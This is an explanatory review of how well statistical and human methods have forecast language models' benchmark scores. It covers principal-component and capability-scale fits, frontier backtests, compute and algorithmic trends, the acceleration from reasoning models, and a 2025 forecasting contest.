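Krajewski and colleagues got small errors by training every model the same way. Ruan and colleagues used models trained by others and replaced compute with ability measured on other benchmarks. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component, which is the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, was roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The first three components together explained about 97%.

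Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed widely. Ten times as much compute raised it by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family and by 0.13 in Meta's older OPT family.

To test the method, the researchers fitted curves to the scores of models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of larger models on four BIG-Bench tasks that others had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many models below the original limit already had near-perfect scores. They also left a mathematics benchmark out of the ability measure. The table gives the typical errors (RMSE) in percentage points, converted from the researchers' mean squared errors.

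| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Results on these four tasks suggest that much of the error on single tasks arises because compute is a poor guide to ability. The comparison is a little unfair to Owen, though, because the compute column omits his correction for the balance of parameters and data. The method also needs the larger model's scores on other benchmarks, so it can't forecast the performance of an untrained model from an unfamiliar family. If the family is known, the missing ability score can be estimated from compute. Pimpale and colleagues object that this ignores improvements in algorithms from one family to the next, which makes the forecasts too low.

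Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than an ordinary backtest provides, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit unreleased models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports a similar analysis of later models. Three components explained about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with compute. This helps to explain Owen's main result, that average scores are more predictable than scores on single tasks. An average over many tasks lies close to the first component, while a single task also depends on skills that compute does little to predict.

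The first component may partly reflect release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores. Adjusting every benchmark for release date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. A large shared factor remains, but 80% probably overstates how much one underlying ability explains.

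### The best model of each period

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the highest score at a given date, because the best models are the most likely to bring new risks. They backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. Two methods used a sigmoid to predict the score directly from scaled compute or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict a model's ability from compute or date, then a sigmoid to predict the score from ability. They measured ability with either a first component like Ruan's or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

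They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's scores. Only frontier models counted towards the error. A model was on the frontier if no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had scored higher. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
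|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting ability from the date, and then scores from ability, worked best. One likely reason is that the sigmoid from ability to score can use all the earlier models, while a direct curve uses only the few at the frontier. The gap between 11.9 and 12.5 is too small to matter, especially since the frontier by compute and the frontier by date contain partly different models.

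Release date is a much worse predictor for models in general, because laboratories release small and large models at the same time. When the researchers predicted every model's score using only the sigmoid step, the error was 14.6 points for predictions based on release date and 10.2 points for those based on compute.

These errors aren't directly comparable to Owen's 6 and 18 points. Owen averaged absolute errors, while the 11.9 is an RMSE, which would correspond to an average miss of about 9.5 if the errors followed a bell curve. Owen's 18 points are also for single BIG-Bench tasks, many of them small, while Pimpale and colleagues predicted whole benchmarks. Owen's errors are for a tenfold step in compute, whereas some of the later test periods lasted only two months. Forecasting two months ahead should be easier, but predicting only record scores may be harder.

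The researchers then forecast scores for January 2026 by predicting Elo rating from date and scores from Elo rating. They expected the best systems to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% in February 2026, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. The researchers had allowed for a delay, since their 95% interval for when systems would reach 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

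Flaws in the benchmark may account for some of the forecast's error. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, usually because the tests rejected correct solutions. If models could never pass these flawed problems, which make up about 16% of the benchmark, the highest possible score would be about 84%, but the forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%.

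But models do pass some of the flawed problems. Epoch AI ran many models on the benchmark, and together they solved 87% of the problems, though no single model solved that many. Epoch AI doubted that errors in the benchmark had held scores down to 80%. Models may have passed some of the flawed problems from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. The 80.9% result therefore reflects flawed tests and prior exposure as well as programming ability, and a 6-point miss is weak evidence for or against the method.

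OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When scores rise this fast, forecasters have little time between getting the first useful data and seeing scores level off.

### Whether the curve stays in place

A curve fitted to current models is useful for forecasting only if it also describes later ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from February 2026, tests this on thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than to the middle of the scores. The 98th percentile shows what developers can get from that compute after further training, and one badly trained model hardly affects it.

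They divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the edge to the models in one period and checked it against those in the next. If the edge had not moved, 98% of the new models would still lie on or below it. On BIG-Bench Hard and three other benchmarks covering science questions, professional knowledge and multi-step reasoning, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of that. More new models than expected scored above the edge on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

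For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated edge on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Because this comparison fixes parameters but not compute, some of the gain could come from training on more text. But the edge for mathematics also rose at fixed compute, mainly among high-compute models. A forecast of mathematics scores based on an old curve would have been far too low.

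Staying within 2 points of 98% on the other four benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds, because up to 4% of new models can exceed the edge, twice the intended share. The measure also ignores how far they exceed it. By this measure, accounting for compute helped only a little. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for predicting the same edge at every amount of compute.

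The researchers also compared the periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, "to avoid extrapolation". They therefore tested whether the relationship between compute and scores lasts over time, whereas Owen tested whether it continues to larger amounts of compute. Someone forecasting the next frontier model needs the relationship to hold in both respects.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

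Ho and colleagues left compute out of the basic model altogether. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. The score of model m on benchmark b depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α for the benchmark:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. The fit doesn't use dates, but the capability of the best models still rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Forecasters can use this trend to predict capability at a future date and convert it to a benchmark score.

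On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a model half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and a model half a unit above it scores 88%. At 0.55 units a year, the best models would go from 12% to 88% in a little under two years.

The conversion depends on knowing the benchmark's difficulty, and Ho and colleagues ran into the same problem Owen had found with scores that have not yet reached the steep part of the curve. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat part, and the fit tends to overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. In the example above, overestimating it by half a unit gives a forecast of 12% when the true score is 50%.

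Epoch AI's difficulty estimates from late 2025 placed the hardest benchmarks well beyond the models of the time, though Epoch warned that these estimates were probably too high. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was among the hard benchmarks. Within a year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a model score of 98% on it.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well a model predicted each next token of an expert's written solution, with extra weight on tokens that matter more, such as rare ones. The aim was to get more information from models that can't yet solve a problem but may still predict the right steps. Measurements from early in a training run predicted later scores, across an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

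Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. A ranking by loss on ordinary web text correlated only 0.36 with the true ranking, while a ranking by their own measure correlated 0.81. Finnveden's and Owen's assumption that models with equal loss get about equal scores therefore looks weak for models that were trained further in different ways.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched in October 2025, is based on the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. It requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Its units are set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

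A separately built scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) correlates at 0.93 with the index across 504 models. This is reassuring but not a demanding test, because the scale also correlates at 0.88 with release date alone. As the paper notes, almost any competent measure of capability would correlate with the index as strongly.

### From compute to dates

Putting a date on one of Owen's forecasts first requires knowing how fast compute grows, and estimates differ. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows tenfold in about two and a half years. Kearns's more recent estimate for a tenfold increase is 1.2 years. The 6-point error for a tenfold increase could therefore apply to a forecast 1.2 years ahead or one two and a half years ahead.

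The forecaster also needs compute data for current models, but developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models. Calculating scaled compute also requires parameter and token counts. The difficulty of getting this data is one reason Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for their final forecasts.

Ho and colleagues studied how much algorithmic improvements raise capability at a given level of compute. They used three Llama families, each containing models trained the same way, to estimate how capability rises with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement among frontier models to algorithms, including better data. By their central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. With compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the frontier's total growth of 0.55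 units a year.

This estimate of the yearly saving in compute is very uncertain, with a plausible range from none to fiftyfold, mainly because how much compute helps differs between the Llama families. A forecast based only on compute could miss most of the progress or very little of it. Even a curve that includes some of the algorithmic gain, as Owen's may, assumes that the gain will continue at its past pace.

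Reasoning models raised that pace. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained base as DeepSeek-V3, so both have the same pretraining compute. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 140, a gain that took the frontier about a year before reasoning models. In data up to September 2026, the frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models. Extending the non-reasoning trend to June 2026 gives about 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.

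The timing and cause of the acceleration are less certain than its size. Epoch AI places it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found the same month, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Their forecast from data up to September 2024 was only slightly too low over the following year. Epoch AI also says progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, since the benchmarks with long records mostly cover programming and mathematics.

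Trends by date can include reasoning models without estimates of their compute. Epoch's trend line for these models reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next frontier model. Epoch calculated the interval assuming the trend continues, so it doesn't allow for another break like the one in 2024.

### How human forecasters did in 2025

Human forecasters can take new methods into account before those methods affect a trend. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. The table compares their median forecasts with the statistical forecasts and the results Epoch AI reported. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems, scored on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. Cybench tests cybersecurity, and OSWorld tests using a computer. The scores in brackets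 are the best scores after o3 arrived.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Median human forecast | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

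On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no progress beyond the earlier best scores, including o3's, would have missed by 30. The forecasters did much better than those in Steinhardt's first contest, whose forecast for MATH was 38 points too low after about a year. But most of them followed AI closely and expected fast progress, so their success may not be representative of forecasters in general. Individual forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show.

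The human and statistical forecasts were nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They differed most on RE-Bench, where the statistical forecast was that the best systems would not match human experts until about December 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this forecast might be too low, because it left out newer reasoning methods and used results from systems that had not been tuned much for the test. The result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems, but it is far closer to the human forecast.

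Cybench was the human forecasters' largest miss. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill, for fear of scrutiny. The statistical forecast was also too low, by 16 points, though neither reason applies to it.
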